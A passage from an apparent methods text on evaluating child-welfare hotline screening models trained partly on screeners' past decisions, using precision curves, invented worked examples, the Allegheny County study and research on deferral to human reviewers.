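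4. At each cut-off p, take the top p% of the ranking and divide the number of cases that have a given outcome by the number selected.
5. Draw one panel per outcome, with the cut-off on the horizontal axis, precision on the vertical axis and one line per model.

Scores from different models are not comparable, so the horizontal axis shows the share of cases selected. In the earlier example of a weighted mix, raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 moved call B's score from about 0.27 to 0.525, although nothing about the call changed. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would select different numbers of calls at the two settings, and a model that selects fewer calls usually looks more precise. At a fixed share, every model selects the same number of cases.

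When cases tie at the cut-off, the developer needs a rule for counting them. Suppose the cut-off selects 250 cases, 240 score above the threshold, and another 30 tie for the last 10 places. If 6 of those 30 ended in removal, the developer can add 10 × 6/30 = 2 removals to the count, which is the average over all ways of breaking the tie.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A test set contains 1,000 investigated cases. Of these, 150 ended in removal and 400 led to an offer of services, with some cases in both groups. The developer has trained three models, with low, medium and high deference to past screening decisions.

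| Cut-off | Deference | Removals found | Precision for removal | Service cases found | Precision for services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (100 cases) | Low | 45 | 45% | 50 | 50% |
| Top 10% (100 cases) | Medium | 45 | 45% | 62 | 62% |
| Top 10% (100 cases) | High | 28 | 28% | 66 | 66% |
| Top 25% (250 cases) | Low | 75 | 30% | 110 | 44% |
| Top 25% (250 cases) | Medium | 70 | 28% | 135 | 54% |
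| Top 25% (250 cases) | High | 50 | 20% | 145 | 58% |

The maximum possible precision for removal at this cut-off is 60%, because there are only 150 removals to fill 250 places. A precision of 30% is therefore half the maximum. For services the maximum is 100%, because the 400 service cases could fill all 250 places. At the top 10%, the maximum is 100% for both.

The precision ceiling for removal stays at 100% until the cut-off, p, reaches 15%, then falls as 0.15/p, to about 43% at a cut-off of 35%. Even a perfect model's line would slope downwards between 25% and 35%, so the slope alone doesn't show that the ranking gets worse there.

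Dividing precision by the outcome's overall frequency makes the panels easier to compare. At the top 25%, precision with low deference is 2.0 times the overall frequency for removals (30% against 15%) but only 1.1 times for service cases (44% against 40%). The corresponding ratios are about 1.9 and 1.35 with medium deference, and about 1.3 and 1.45 with high deference.

The same counts also give recall, the share of all removals that a model finds. Recall equals precision × p / base rate, where the base rate is the share of test cases with the outcome. For low deference at the top 25%, that is 0.30 × 0.25 / 0.15 = 50%, or 75 of the 150 removals. At a given cut-off, p and the base rate are the same for every model, so the model with the highest precision also has the highest recall.

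### Exchange rates between settings

Counts show the trade-off more directly than percentages. At the top 25%, moving from low to medium deference loses 5 removals and gains 25 service cases, or five service cases for each removal lost. Moving from medium to high loses 20 removals and gains 10 service cases, so the agency loses two removals for each extra service case.

Comparing only the two extremes would hide this difference. From low to high, the agency loses 25 removals and gains 35 service cases, an average of 1.4 cases gained for each removal lost. That average combines a step that gains more cases per removal lost with one that gains fewer.

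The rates also depend on the cut-off. At the top 10%, moving from low to medium gains 12 service cases and loses no removals. Moving from medium to high gains 4 more service cases but loses 17 removals, or more than four for each service case gained.

A single case can have both outcomes, so these exchanges are not simple swaps of one family for another. Suppose the agency offered services to 120 of the 150 families that had a child removed, including 60 of the 75 found with low deference, 56 of the 70 found with medium and 40 of the 50 found with high. The number of selected families with at least one of the two outcomes is then:

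- low: 75 + 110 − 60 = 125
- medium: 70 + 135 − 56 = 149
- high: 50 + 145 − 40 = 155.

The same subtraction gives the number of families who were offered services and kept their children, whom the removal label misses. There are 50 at low deference, 79 at medium and 105 at high. Moving from medium to high adds 26 of these families, although total service cases rise by only 10. A developer who suspects a construct gap should plot these families in a separate panel.

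### Reading between two cut-offs

A precision curve is cumulative, so the figure at 25% includes all the cases in the top 10%. An agency deciding whether to expand from 100 cases to 250 needs to know about the 150 cases it would add. Subtracting the counts gives:

| Deference | Removals in ranks 101 to 250 | Service cases in ranks 101 to 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
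| Medium | 25 of 150 (17%) | 73 of 150 (49%) |
| High | 22 of 150 (15%) | 79 of 150 (53%) |

With low deference, 40% of the 150 added cases are service cases, which is also the base rate in the test set, so the agency could have expected to find as many by drawing 150 cases at random. This is hard to see from the cumulative precision of 44%, because the first 100 cases raise it. With high deference, the added cases are no better than a random draw for finding removals, which make up 15% of both the added cases and the test set.

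### Why the lines meet at the right

When the cut-off reaches 100%, every model selects all 1,000 cases. The order no longer matters, so every line in the removal panel ends at 150/1,000 = 15% and every line in the services panel ends at 40%.

The lines must also get closer before that point. At a cut-off of 90%, each model leaves out only 100 cases. If all 100 ended in removal, the remaining 900 would include the other 50 removals, for a precision of 50/900, or 5.6%. If none of them did, the 900 would include all 150, for a precision of 16.7%. The best and worst possible rankings therefore differ in precision by only 11 percentage points. Two lines that nearly touch at high cut-offs can come from models that rank cases very differently.

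The left end of each line depends on very few cases. The top 1% of this test set is 10 cases, and replacing one of them can move precision by 10 percentage points. Large jumps and crossings there are often due to chance.

### Distinguishing a difference from chance

At the top 25%, the removal lines for low and medium deference are two percentage points apart, a difference of five cases. Whether that is a real loss depends on the cases that only one model selects, because the cases selected by both cancel out.

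Suppose medium deference replaces 60 of the 250 cases, and the 60 dropped cases include 15 removals while the 60 added cases include 10. If the two rankings were equally good at finding removals, each of these 25 removals would be equally likely to be in either group. The difference in removals between the groups would then have a standard deviation of √25 = 5, so a loss of 5 could easily be chance.

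For services, suppose 15 of the cases that drop out are service cases, and 40 of those that come in are. The standard deviation is √55, or about 7.4, so the gain of 25 is more than three times as large. In this example, the developer could be fairly confident about the gain but much less confident about the loss, which is a reason to collect more test cases before concluding that medium deference loses almost nothing on the main label.

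This calculation applies to a cut-off that the developer chose beforehand. Someone who searches the whole curve for the widest gap between two lines is more likely to find a large gap by chance than someone who checks a single point.

### The Allegheny County test

The 2022 revision of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* uses precision curves to test its methods on 46,544 referrals to the child-abuse hotline from 2010 to 2014. The primary label is removal from home within 730 days. The researchers kept services and substantiation out of training so they could use them for evaluation.

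The screeners made all these decisions before the county introduced its risk score. A model trained on later decisions would also learn indirectly from the scores the screeners had seen.

The researchers trained the models on 75% of the data and tested them on the other 25%, about 11,600 referrals. They did this for ten different splits, which shows whether a result depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. The ten results are not independent, however. If the splits are random, any two test sets share about a quarter of their cases, and any two training sets share about three quarters. All ten splits also use data from the same county and period, so the results cannot show how the models would perform elsewhere or after practice changed.

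The study treats cut-offs between 25% and 35% as the practical range. Differences between the curves matter most there, because an advantage at the top 2% or the top 80% is of little use to an agency that never operates at those levels. Other agencies may need to look at a different part of the curves, because the share of child-maltreatment referrals that American states accepted in 2017 ranged from 16% to 98%.

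### Comparing the five models

The study compared the same types of model as in the simulated hospital: the outcome model, the decision model, the hybrid, label amalgamation and standard learning to defer. The outcome model was trained to predict removal, which gave it an advantage on that outcome. None of the models was trained on services or substantiation, so none had a similar advantage there.

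Label amalgamation improved precision for cases where screeners had recognised a risk that the removal label did not fully capture. The journal version reports better prediction, which for the hotline must refer to the construct gap, since amalgamation can improve precision on services and substantiation while reducing it on removal. An agency that cared only about forecasting removals would have little reason to prefer amalgamation.

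The case for amalgamation depends on it beating both the decision model and the outcome model on the two held-out outcomes. If following the screeners in every case were the best way to find families who needed services, there would be no reason to defer to them only on the high-consistency set.

Calls that screeners almost always investigate fill the top of the hybrid's ranking, so its precision curve has to be read differently. If these calls made up 20% of the test cases, the hybrid's precision at cut-offs up to 20% would be measured almost entirely on them, and the outcome model would affect the selection only beyond that point.

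Standard learning to defer is harder still to place on a precision curve, because it gives no score to the cases it defers to a person. Using the screener's recorded decision as the score would not solve this. Screeners chose to investigate every test case that has a recorded outcome, so every deferred case would score 1 and go to the top of the ranking. The curve would then show which cases the model deferred, but not whether screeners could tell the serious ones from the rest.

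### What happened when the model relied more on people

The types of model differ in how they combine the two sources as well as in how much they defer, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of deference. A sensitivity analysis in the 2022 revision comes closer by using label amalgamation throughout and varying the thresholds that determine which cases take their label from the screener.

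| Setting | δ | γ₁ | γ₂ | γ₃ | Precision for removal, against the main setting | Precision for services and substantiation, against the main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliance on people | 0.05 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.002 | Lower | Higher |
| Main setting | 0.05 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.002 | – | – |
| Less reliance on people | 0.05 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.002 | Higher | Lower |

As the model took more of its labels from human decisions, it became worse at identifying children whom the county later removed from their homes and better at identifying families who received services or had an allegation substantiated. This is the most direct evidence for the trade-off on real data.

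The parameter γ₁ sets the minimum centre of mass. If k screeners have equal influence and the others have none, the centre of mass is the average of the ranks 1 to k, which is (k + 1)/2. A value of 2 therefore corresponds to three equally influential screeners, 4 to seven, and 6 to eleven. The loosest setting accepts near-certain decisions that rest on the habits of only a few people, provided their influence is sufficiently aligned. The strictest setting requires much broader support.

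The other two thresholds stayed the same. With γ₃ fixed at 0.002, near-certain cases on which every screener's influence was below 0.002 could enter the high-consistency set whatever the values of γ₁ and γ₂. The three sets therefore have these cases in common, and the lines differ because of the additional cases that the looser thresholds let in.

The loss on removal comes from the changed labels. If the looser setting adds 500 investigated calls, of which 25 ended in removal, the labels of the other 475 change from 0 to 1. Similar calls then get high scores, and some enter the top 25% in place of calls that are more likely to end in removal.

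The method does not guarantee the gain on the other outcomes. If the additional decisions had been careless, the model would have learned to rank calls by something unrelated to need, and precision would probably have fallen in all three panels. Instead, precision rose for services and substantiation, which is evidence that the screeners' consistent decisions contain information about those outcomes that the removal label lacks. The hotline result is therefore more informative than the simulation, in which the researchers gave the experts that knowledge.

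But the choice of outcomes can exaggerate this evidence. If a developer searches through twenty recorded outcomes and keeps the two that past decisions track best, a model trained on those decisions will probably do well on them. The result is more convincing if the developer chooses the outcomes before looking at the curves, based on what experts say they are trying to achieve. Services and substantiation are reasonably good choices by that standard, because both are obviously connected to whether a call deserved an investigation.

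There are also only three settings, which are enough to establish a direction but too few to show whether the exchange rate worsens suddenly, as it does between medium and high deference in the invented example. Because γ₁ and γ₂ changed together, the analysis cannot separate the effect of requiring more screeners from the effect of requiring closer alignment. It also doesn't show the effect of changing δ, which sets how certain a decision must be to count.

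Threshold values are also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Moving γ₁ from 4 to 2 might relabel thousands of cases at one hotline and a handful at another. A developer repeating the analysis should record how many training labels change at each setting and how many of the top 25% of test cases are replaced. The developer could then compare agencies by plotting precision against those numbers.

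### A gain in need or a gain in agreement

An agency's staff decide on both services and substantiation, so these are not independent measurements of a family's situation. Because those staff may share the screeners' training, rules and assumptions, some of the gain in the sensitivity analysis may reflect agreement among staff.

Suppose 100 calls concern parents with an old drug conviction, and only 20 of the families need help. Screeners investigate 95 of the calls because they regard any drug history as a warning sign. Caseworkers share that view and offer services to 70 of the 95 families. A model that defers to the screeners moves such calls up the ranking, and its precision for services rises because about 74% of the investigated families received an offer, even though only about a fifth of them needed help.

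Substantiation has a similar weakness. It is a more demanding test than an offer of services because investigators must find evidence, but they differ in what evidence they accept as enough. They may also search harder when the report describes a kind of family the agency already considers risky. Cases where abuse occurred but left little evidence count as failures of the model.

The removal label also has this problem. A court outside the agency must approve each removal, but it relies heavily on what caseworkers report. A fall in precision for removal therefore means worse prediction of one official response, and part of the apparent trade-off is between predicting responses at different stages of the same system.

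An outcome recorded elsewhere can help show whether higher precision for services reflects families' needs or only agreement among staff. The developers of the county's tool used hospital visits for injuries this way. If more deference raised precision for services and left precision for injury visits unchanged, the extra families might have needs that do not lead to injury, or the staff might only be agreeing with one another. If it raised both, agreement among staff would be a much less likely explanation, because caseworkers do not decide which children get hurt.

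An independent review of past files could answer more of the question if it focused on the families who enter or drop out of the top 25% when deference increases. With the invented figures above, the agency would learn far more from a sample of the 60 cases that enter and the 60 that drop out than from 120 cases chosen at random, because most random cases would be treated the same under both settings.

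### The calls that the test leaves out

The curves measure precision only among investigated cases, because the county has no removal, service or substantiation outcomes for the others. A new model would have to rank all calls, including the kinds that screeners usually turn away, and how it compares with other models can be different on that full list.

Suppose the 1,000 investigated cases in the worked example came from 2,000 calls, and screeners turned the other 1,000 away. The agency wants to select 400 of the 2,000. The low-deference model picks 250 investigated calls, 75 of which led to removals, and 150 calls that screeners turned away. The medium-deference model has learned to rank more of the turned-away calls low, so it picks only 70 of them, along with 330 investigated calls, 83 of which led to removals.

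Let x be the share of the selected turned-away calls that would have ended in removal after an investigation, and assume that it is the same for both models. The totals are

low: 75 + 150x, medium: 83 + 70x.

They are equal when x = 8/80, or 10%. Medium deference finds more removals than low deference if x is lower, which reverses their order on the curve, and fewer if x is higher. We can't determine x from the test set.

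Testing only on investigated calls can also make deference look worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 calls look harmless in the database and screeners investigate only 20 of them, each because the caller said something alarming. Eight of the 20 end in removal. The test includes only those 20 calls, so the removal rate is 40%, and a model that ranks such calls low appears to have missed eight removals. But if the other 980 families were safe, the true rate in the group is 0.8%, and a low score was reasonable given the information in the database. This could explain some of the loss on removal in the Allegheny analysis, because amalgamation gives the label 0 to calls that screeners consistently turn away.

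Weighting each investigated call by 1/P(D=1 | X) would not solve this, because the screeners chose the 20 calls based on something missing from the database. Each of those calls would count as 50, so the weighted data would contain 8 × 50 = 400 removals instead of 8.

The cut-offs on the curves also do not translate directly into workloads, because the top 25% of investigated cases is not the top 25% of all calls. In the example, the low-deference model's threshold for selecting 250 of the 1,000 investigated cases selects 400 of the 2,000 calls, or 20%. An agency should set its threshold using the scores of all recent calls, which it can do without knowing any outcomes. It can then find where that threshold falls on the curve for investigated cases.

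### Results by race at the 25% cut-off

A model can improve its overall precision while changing which families an agency investigates. The study therefore breaks down its results by race at the 25% cut-off, the lower end of its practical range. The same kind of check exposed the universal prejudice against women in the simulated hospital, and here the study applies it to real calls.

At a hotline, a rise in the share of a group selected can be the warning sign. In the hospital, being selected meant receiving care, so the danger was a sharp fall in the share of women selected. Being selected at a hotline means being investigated, which can bring help but is also an intrusion and may end with the loss of a child. Deference would raise the share of Black children selected if screeners have been too quick to investigate Black families, and lower it if they have overlooked Black families who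 wanted support.

Suppose the 1,000 test cases include 400 Black children and 600 others. At the 25% cut-off, the low-deference model selects 110 Black children (27.5%) and 140 others (23.3%), while the medium-deference model selects 120 (30.0%) and 130 (21.7%). Shifting only ten places from one group to the other doubles the gap in selection rates, from 4.2 to 8.3 percentage points.

To assess whether those ten places reflect need, the agency could compare what share of the selected families in each group received services. A much lower share among Black families would suggest that the model was selecting them on weaker grounds. A similar share would be only mildly reassuring, because caseworkers who shared the screeners' prejudice might also offer services to Black families more readily.

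The gap between groups also depends on whether the comparison starts from all calls or only from investigated cases. Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 calls about Black children and 1,000 about others, and screeners investigate 600 of the first group and 400 of the second. A model that selects 25% of the investigated cases in each group shows no gap among those cases, but it selects 150 of the 1,000 calls about Black children and 100 of the 1,000 about others. To include the screening step, the agency would have to score every call and compare selection rates across all calls, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

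The breakdown at one cut-off also can't be assumed to hold at others. If the calls that screeners consistently investigate mostly concern one group, more deference may change the racial make-up of the top 25% a great deal and that of the top 35% much less, because the larger selection has room for calls that no longer fit in the smaller one. An agency considering cut-offs from 25% to 35% should repeat the breakdown at both ends and give an uncertainty range for each group, since the smaller group's figures will be based on fewer families.

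## Choosing the degree of deference

Precision curves show what an agency gains and loses at each degree of deference, but the right degree depends on how much each outcome matters to the agency. When no model in a set beats another on every objective, *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) treats them all as equally valid choices. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) presents a way to compute a whole trade-off curve that takes little computation, but describes choosing a point on the curve as an open problem that gets harder with more objectives.

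An agency can narrow the choice by fixing the cut-off, discarding any setting that does worse than another on every outcome, and applying a prewritten rule to the rest.

### The cut-off comes first

The best degree of deference can change with the cut-off, as in the worked example with 1,000 investigated cases. Someone who chose both together could therefore pick the point on the curves that makes the results look best.

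The cut-off should come from the agency's capacity. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* based its practical range of 25% to 35% on Allegheny County's resources, which were enough to investigate about 40% of calls, and on the many calls that screeners sent on because of what the caller said. Another agency can make a similar estimate from its own figures. If staff can investigate 40 of every 100 calls, and 12 will go ahead whatever their score, the model can only affect the other 28 places, which go to the highest-scoring 32% of the remaining 88 calls.

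### Settings that lose on every outcome

An agency has no reason to keep a setting if another does at least as well on every outcome it cares about and better on at least one. Suppose a fourth model in the worked example finds 66 removals and 128 service cases in the top 25%. Medium deference finds 70 and 135, so the agency can discard the fourth model. Low, medium and high deference all remain options, because the model finds fewer removals but more service cases with each step up in deference. At the top 10%, the agency can also discard low deference, which finds as many removals as medium deference but 12 fewer service cases.

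The agency needs a complete list of outcomes before it rules out any setting. A setting that does worse than another on both removals and services might still identify more children who later go to hospital with injuries. A slightly worse result may also be due to chance.

All three Allegheny settings would remain after this step, because none beat another on every outcome. A developer who wants more settings to compare should start by varying γ₂, the threshold for aligned influence, because in the Allegheny data it had more effect than γ₁ on how many cases took their label from the screener.

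### A floor on precision for the main label

The simplest rule is to set a minimum precision for the primary label and, among the settings that meet it, choose the one that does best on the other outcomes. Suppose the agency requires 27% precision for removal at the top 25%, because its current tool achieves that. Low deference (30%) and medium deference (28%) meet the minimum, but high deference (20%) does not. The agency chooses medium deference because it finds more service cases than low deference does.

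This rule assumes that no gain in services can make up for falling below the floor, and that removals beyond the floor have no value. Few people would defend either assumption in its strict form, and a small change in the floor can change the choice. With a floor of 29%, the agency would have to choose low deference, giving up 25 service cases to keep five removals.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, worked out the best rule for a deferral model that has to meet such constraints. The constraints can include a limit on how many cases go to a person, a maximum rate for one type of error, or a maximum difference between groups. For each case, the system chooses between predicting a label and deferring by comparing

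benefit − k · (contribution to the constrained quantity),

where k is a fixed multiplier. With one constraint, the constrained quantity moves in one direction as k increases, so a developer can adjust k on held-out data until the system meets the limit.

The same reasoning applies to a hotline that wants to find as many service cases as possible while meeting a floor for removal. It would rank calls by

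P(services | X) + k · P(removal | X)

and raise k until precision for removal reached the floor. A floor therefore implies a weight, even if nobody has stated one. If the agency needs k = 8 to meet its floor, it is giving up as many as eight expected service cases for one more expected removal. It should calculate this figure and ask whether it would have agreed to that exchange.

Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on records of 7,214 criminal defendants, 1,000 of which included people's predictions of reoffending. They limited the difference between the shares of white and non-white defendants who the system predicted would reoffend. Their method could achieve smaller differences than two earlier methods, but it was not necessarily more accurate when the difference did not matter. In a second test, on 1.6 million survey records, they simulated an expert who was 85% accurate for white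 people and 60% accurate for others. The limits they set also held on new data, and accuracy rose as they loosened them. Both tests treated the recorded label as the truth.

### Explicit weights

An agency can also state directly how many service cases are worth as much as one removal found. If that number is v, the value of each setting at the top 25% is v times its removals plus its service cases.

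| Deference | Value | v = 10 | v = 3 | v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75v + 110 | **860** | 335 | 129 |
| Medium | 70v + 135 | 835 | **345** | 153 |
| High | 50v + 145 | 645 | 295 | **158** |

Medium deference beats low when 70v + 135 is greater than 75v + 110, that is, when v is below 5. High beats medium when v is below 0.5. People who put v between 0.5 and 5 should therefore all choose medium deference, even if they disagree about the exact value. The agency only needs to decide whether v is below 0.5, between 0.5 and 5, or above 5.

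The rule assumes a constant exchange rate, so the fiftieth removal found is worth as much as the first. It can also skip a reasonable compromise. If medium deference found only 112 service cases, it would beat low deference only when v was below 0.4 and high deference only when v was above 1.65. The rule would therefore never select medium deference, although setting a floor of 27% would lead to that choice.

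The agency also has to decide how to count a family with both outcomes. The formula above counts such a family twice, with a total value of v + 1. If an offer of services adds nothing once a court has removed the child, service cases should count only when there was no removal. There are 50 of these at low deference, 79 at medium and 105 at high. Medium then beats low when v is below 5.8, and high beats medium when v is below 1.3. At v = 1, this change in counting is enough to move the choice from medium deference to high.

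The exchange rate v expresses how much the agency values one outcome relative to the other, while the weight w determines how much a model trained on a mix of labels relies on past decisions. An agency that thinks removals and service cases matter equally should still compare the outcomes at several settings of w and choose the one with the highest total value under v, rather than setting w to 0.5 by default.

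Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, applied weights to the scores themselves. They estimated a separate score for each of two objectives, which they called profit and welfare, and selected a case when

(1 − α) · profit score + α · welfare score ≥ 0.

A hotline with a fixed number of places would rank calls by this sum. If removal replaces profit and services replace welfare, α = 0.25 corresponds to v = 3. Rolf and colleagues proved that no rule using only these two scores can do better if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the average outcomes among cases with a given pair of scores equal those scores. If the scores are inaccurate, the loss is at most the weighted sum of their average errors. With α = 0.25 and average errors of 0.04 for profit and 0.12 for welfare, the loss is at most 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.06.

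They also applied the method to about 40,000 YouTube videos and found that it could greatly raise average quality with almost no loss of user engagement. The first step away from a single objective can therefore sacrifice little of that objective, as does the step from low to medium deference in the worked example. A hotline that used this method would need a model trained on services, so it could no longer use services as an independent check.

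An agency might be able to infer its weights from past staff decisions, a problem that *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analysed for yes-or-no decisions. A person who minimises expected loss acts whenever the probability that action is needed is at least c, where c is the loss from acting needlessly and 1 − c is the loss from failing to act when needed. If doctors start treating suspected heart attacks at a probability of 20%, then c = 0.2, and they consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

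Only uncertain cases provide evidence about c. If it were obvious whether each patient had had a heart attack, doctors with very different values would make the same decisions. The number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p_c · ε), where p_c measures how many cases have probabilities close to c. Cases on which all screeners agree may be useful as training labels, but they are probably poor evidence of how screeners weigh mistakes. The method also requires the true probability that each action is needed, which nobody can estimate for Yc from hotline records. Even a perfect estimate of c would describe the trade-off staff have been making, which may not be the one the agency wants.

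### A panel-reviewed sample

A third rule replaces the recorded outcomes with an independent review of past files. Without seeing the models' scores, a panel judges whether each child in a sample was at risk. The agency then chooses the setting that selects the most children whom the panel judged to be at risk. This rule needs no exchange rate, because the panel's judgment is a single outcome that stands in for Yc.

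The panel only needs to review the cases that the settings treat differently. Suppose it finds a child at risk in 24 of the 60 cases that medium deference drops and in 36 of the 60 that it adds. The gain is 12 children, but if the two settings were equally good, the standard deviation of the difference would be √60, or about 7.7, so the gain could be due to chance. With three times as many cases and the same proportions, the difference would be about 2.7 standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence.

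The panel can also judge calls that nobody investigated, which precision curves leave out. Those files contain less information, though, and may hold little more than the screener's notes.

This rule assumes that the panel's judgment is closer to Yc than the recorded outcomes are, and that its members do not make the same mistakes as the screeners. A yes-or-no judgment also gives a child in mild need the same weight as one in serious danger. A panel that grades severity avoids this problem, but the agency then has to decide how much weight to give each grade.

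### Who sets the floor or the weights

The child-welfare agency's leaders should make this choice, because weighing removals against services is a judgment about what the agency is for, and they are accountable for that judgment. They should first hear from screeners, caseworkers and families who have been through an investigation. Developers should not decide alone, and neither should screeners, since the setting determines how far the tool repeats the screeners' own past decisions.

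The developer should explain the consequences in terms of families, because "five fewer removals found and 25 more service cases" is easier to discuss than a change in γ₂. The agency should record the rule and the reasons for it before anyone knows which setting the rule will select. Otherwise, people who already prefer a setting can look for a floor that produces it.

### Checking that the gap is real

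The difference between two settings can be smaller than the sampling error. With medium deference, 70 of the 250 selected cases are removals, so precision is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 34%. The true precision may therefore be below a floor of 27%. Even with 2,900 selected cases, about as many as the top 25% of an Allegheny test set, the interval would be 26.4% to 29.6%. An agency that must meet its floor should require the lower end of the interval to be above that floor.

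To compare two settings, the developer should score both on the same test set, subtract one result from the other, and repeat this over several random splits of the data. Comparing a separate interval for each setting works poorly because some test sets contain more removals than others, which affects both settings. Children from the same call should stay in the same part of each split, as in the Allegheny study. Otherwise the model might train on one sibling and be tested on another.

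Suppose ten such splits, each with 75% of the cases for training and 25% for testing, give these advantages for low deference over medium in precision for removal, in percentage points:

2, −1, 4, 1, 3, 5, 0, 2, 1, 3.

The advantage averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1.83. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.58, which is too small because the splits overlap, as they did in the Allegheny study. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1/10 + 25/75 instead of 1/10, which raises the standard error to 1.20. The advantage is then only 1.7 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. A ten-point advantage for medium deference on services would be clear even with a standard error twice as large.

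The developer should also apply the whole selection rule to each split. If it selects medium deference in nine splits out of ten, the choice is fairly stable. If the selections are divided almost evenly between two settings, the data don't show which is better, and the agency may prefer the one that is easier to explain.

The setting that scores best out of many will usually look better than it is, because its score is partly luck. The developer should therefore set aside some cases, ideally the most recent ones, before trying any settings, and use them once to test the chosen setting. If that setting fails, the agency needs new cases for the next test, because trying the runner-up on the same cases would make them part of the data used to choose a setting.

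### When human input cannot change the action

Human decisions may contain information that the recorded outcome lacks and still make no difference to what an agency does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure this difference with a quantity they call boundary regret. It is the expected reward an agency would lose if it received a person's opinion but kept the action that the model alone had recommended:

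boundary regret = (reward of the best action given the opinion) − (reward of the model's action given the opinion).

The average boundary regret over the opinions the person might give equals the value of consulting that person. This value is zero if no possible opinion would change the best action.

Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a child is at risk. There is a 25% chance that the screener who takes the call will be worried, which would raise the probability of risk to 60%. Otherwise, it would fall to 20%. The agency can investigate or leave the family alone.

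If the two kinds of correct decision are equally valuable, with a reward of 1 each, the agency should investigate when the probability is above 1/2. Using the model alone, it would not investigate. When the screener is worried, investigating has an expected reward of 0.60 and not investigating has 0.40, so ignoring the screener's opinion lowers the expected reward by 0.20. The screener is worried a quarter of the time, so consulting them raises the average reward by 0.05.

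If investigating a child at risk is worth 5 and leaving a safe family alone is still worth 1, the threshold falls to 1/6. All three probabilities (20%, 30% and 60%) are above it, so the agency should investigate regardless of what the screener thinks. If the rewards are reversed, the threshold rises to 5/6 and the agency should never investigate this call. The screener knows just as much in all three cases, but that knowledge has value only when the threshold is 1/2.

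Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. They paired a classifier with each of five radiologists on each of five conditions, making 25 reader-task pairs. The correct answer for each image was the majority view of the other four radiologists. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between how much the radiologist's reading improved the model's prediction and how much it improved the decision.

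| Threshold | Average correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| 1/6 | −0.051 | 15 of 25 | 28.3% |
| 5/6 | −0.112 | 0 of 7 | 97.4% |

The last column covers the tenth of cases on which the model and the radiologist disagreed most. At a threshold of 5/6, the radiologist's reading had no decision value for any image in 18 of the 25 pairs, so the correlation is based on only seven pairs. The result at 1/6 is also uncertain, because it became positive when the researchers used six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists. The average correlations were then +0.470 at 1/2, +0.196 at 1/6 and −0.056 at 5/6, the same order as before. Other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so a reading could appear informative partly because colleagues make similar judgments.

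The study also tested ways of choosing which images a radiologist should review. With a threshold of 1/2 and enough time to review 10% of the images, choosing by expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088, compared with 0.074 for choosing the images closest to the threshold, 0.046 for choosing those on which the radiologist would add the most information, and 0.039 for choosing at random. With a threshold of 5/6, no usable method raised the average reward by more than about 0.003.

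These calculations depend on using the right rewards. When the researchers chose images using the 1/2 threshold but measured results with the rewards that correspond to the 1/6 threshold, average reward at a 20% review budget fell from 0.961 to 0.894. The two methods chose no images in common. Shah and colleagues recommend reporting results under several rewards stated in advance, and call the choice between contested objectives "a governance decision".

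For a model trained on past decisions, more deference matters only if it moves cases across the cut-off. If going from low to medium deference replaced 3 of the 250 cases instead of 60, the agency would have little reason to argue about the setting, even if the screeners know a lot. A test that detects expert knowledge, such as the one by Alur and colleagues that swaps decisions within pairs, does not measure how many cases would cross the cut-off.

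### Two thresholds with review between them

An agency can also use two thresholds to decide which cases a person reviews. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a system that rejects cases that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The agency sets a review budget and looks for the pair of thresholds that performs best within it.

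If every error is equally bad and reviewers are always right, reviewing a case with probability p prevents an expected min(p, 1 − p) errors. This is largest at p = 0.5, so the agency should review the cases closest to that value. The best range is different for other measures. For F1, which combines precision and recall, the best single cut-off is half the highest achievable F1. If the highest achievable F1 is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.3, and the most useful reviews are no longer centred on 0.5.

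Muric and Minton tested the framework only on simulated scores, most of them near 0 or 1. They found that extra review had diminishing returns and eventually added very little. Their main formula counts only true positives, so a system could maximise it by accepting every case without any review. An agency should instead use the total number of correct decisions, which they mention as an alternative, or a measure based on costs.

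*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) drops the assumption of perfect reviewers. If a reviewer is right with probability a, the expected cost of a review is

c_h + (1 − a) · (p · c_FN + (1 − p) · c_FP),

where c_h is the cost of the reviewer's time, c_FN is the cost of a missed case and c_FP is the cost of a false alarm. A case should go to a person if this is less than the expected cost of deciding automatically. If there is time for only k reviews, the agency should choose the k cases with the largest savings and stop early if the savings run out.

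Suppose a missed case costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.2. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the agency should review cases with probabilities between about 3% and 37%. If they are right only 80% of the time, the range shrinks to between about 5% and 21%. Both ranges are below 50% because a missed case costs much more than a false alarm. A fixed budget doesn't account for waiting times, but the method of Saketos and colleagues does.

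A screener at Allegheny's hotline already considers every call, so the two thresholds could instead determine which calls a second screener or a supervisor should see. Like standard learning to defer, the method evaluates reviewers against a recorded outcome.

### Setting the preference in training or afterwards

A developer can build the agency's preferences into training or apply them to a finished model's scores. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for preferences about which errors are worse. They trained some models with one class weighted 99 times as heavily as any other, as an agency might if missing a case of pneumonia were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained others without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards, then judged both approaches by the weighted objective.

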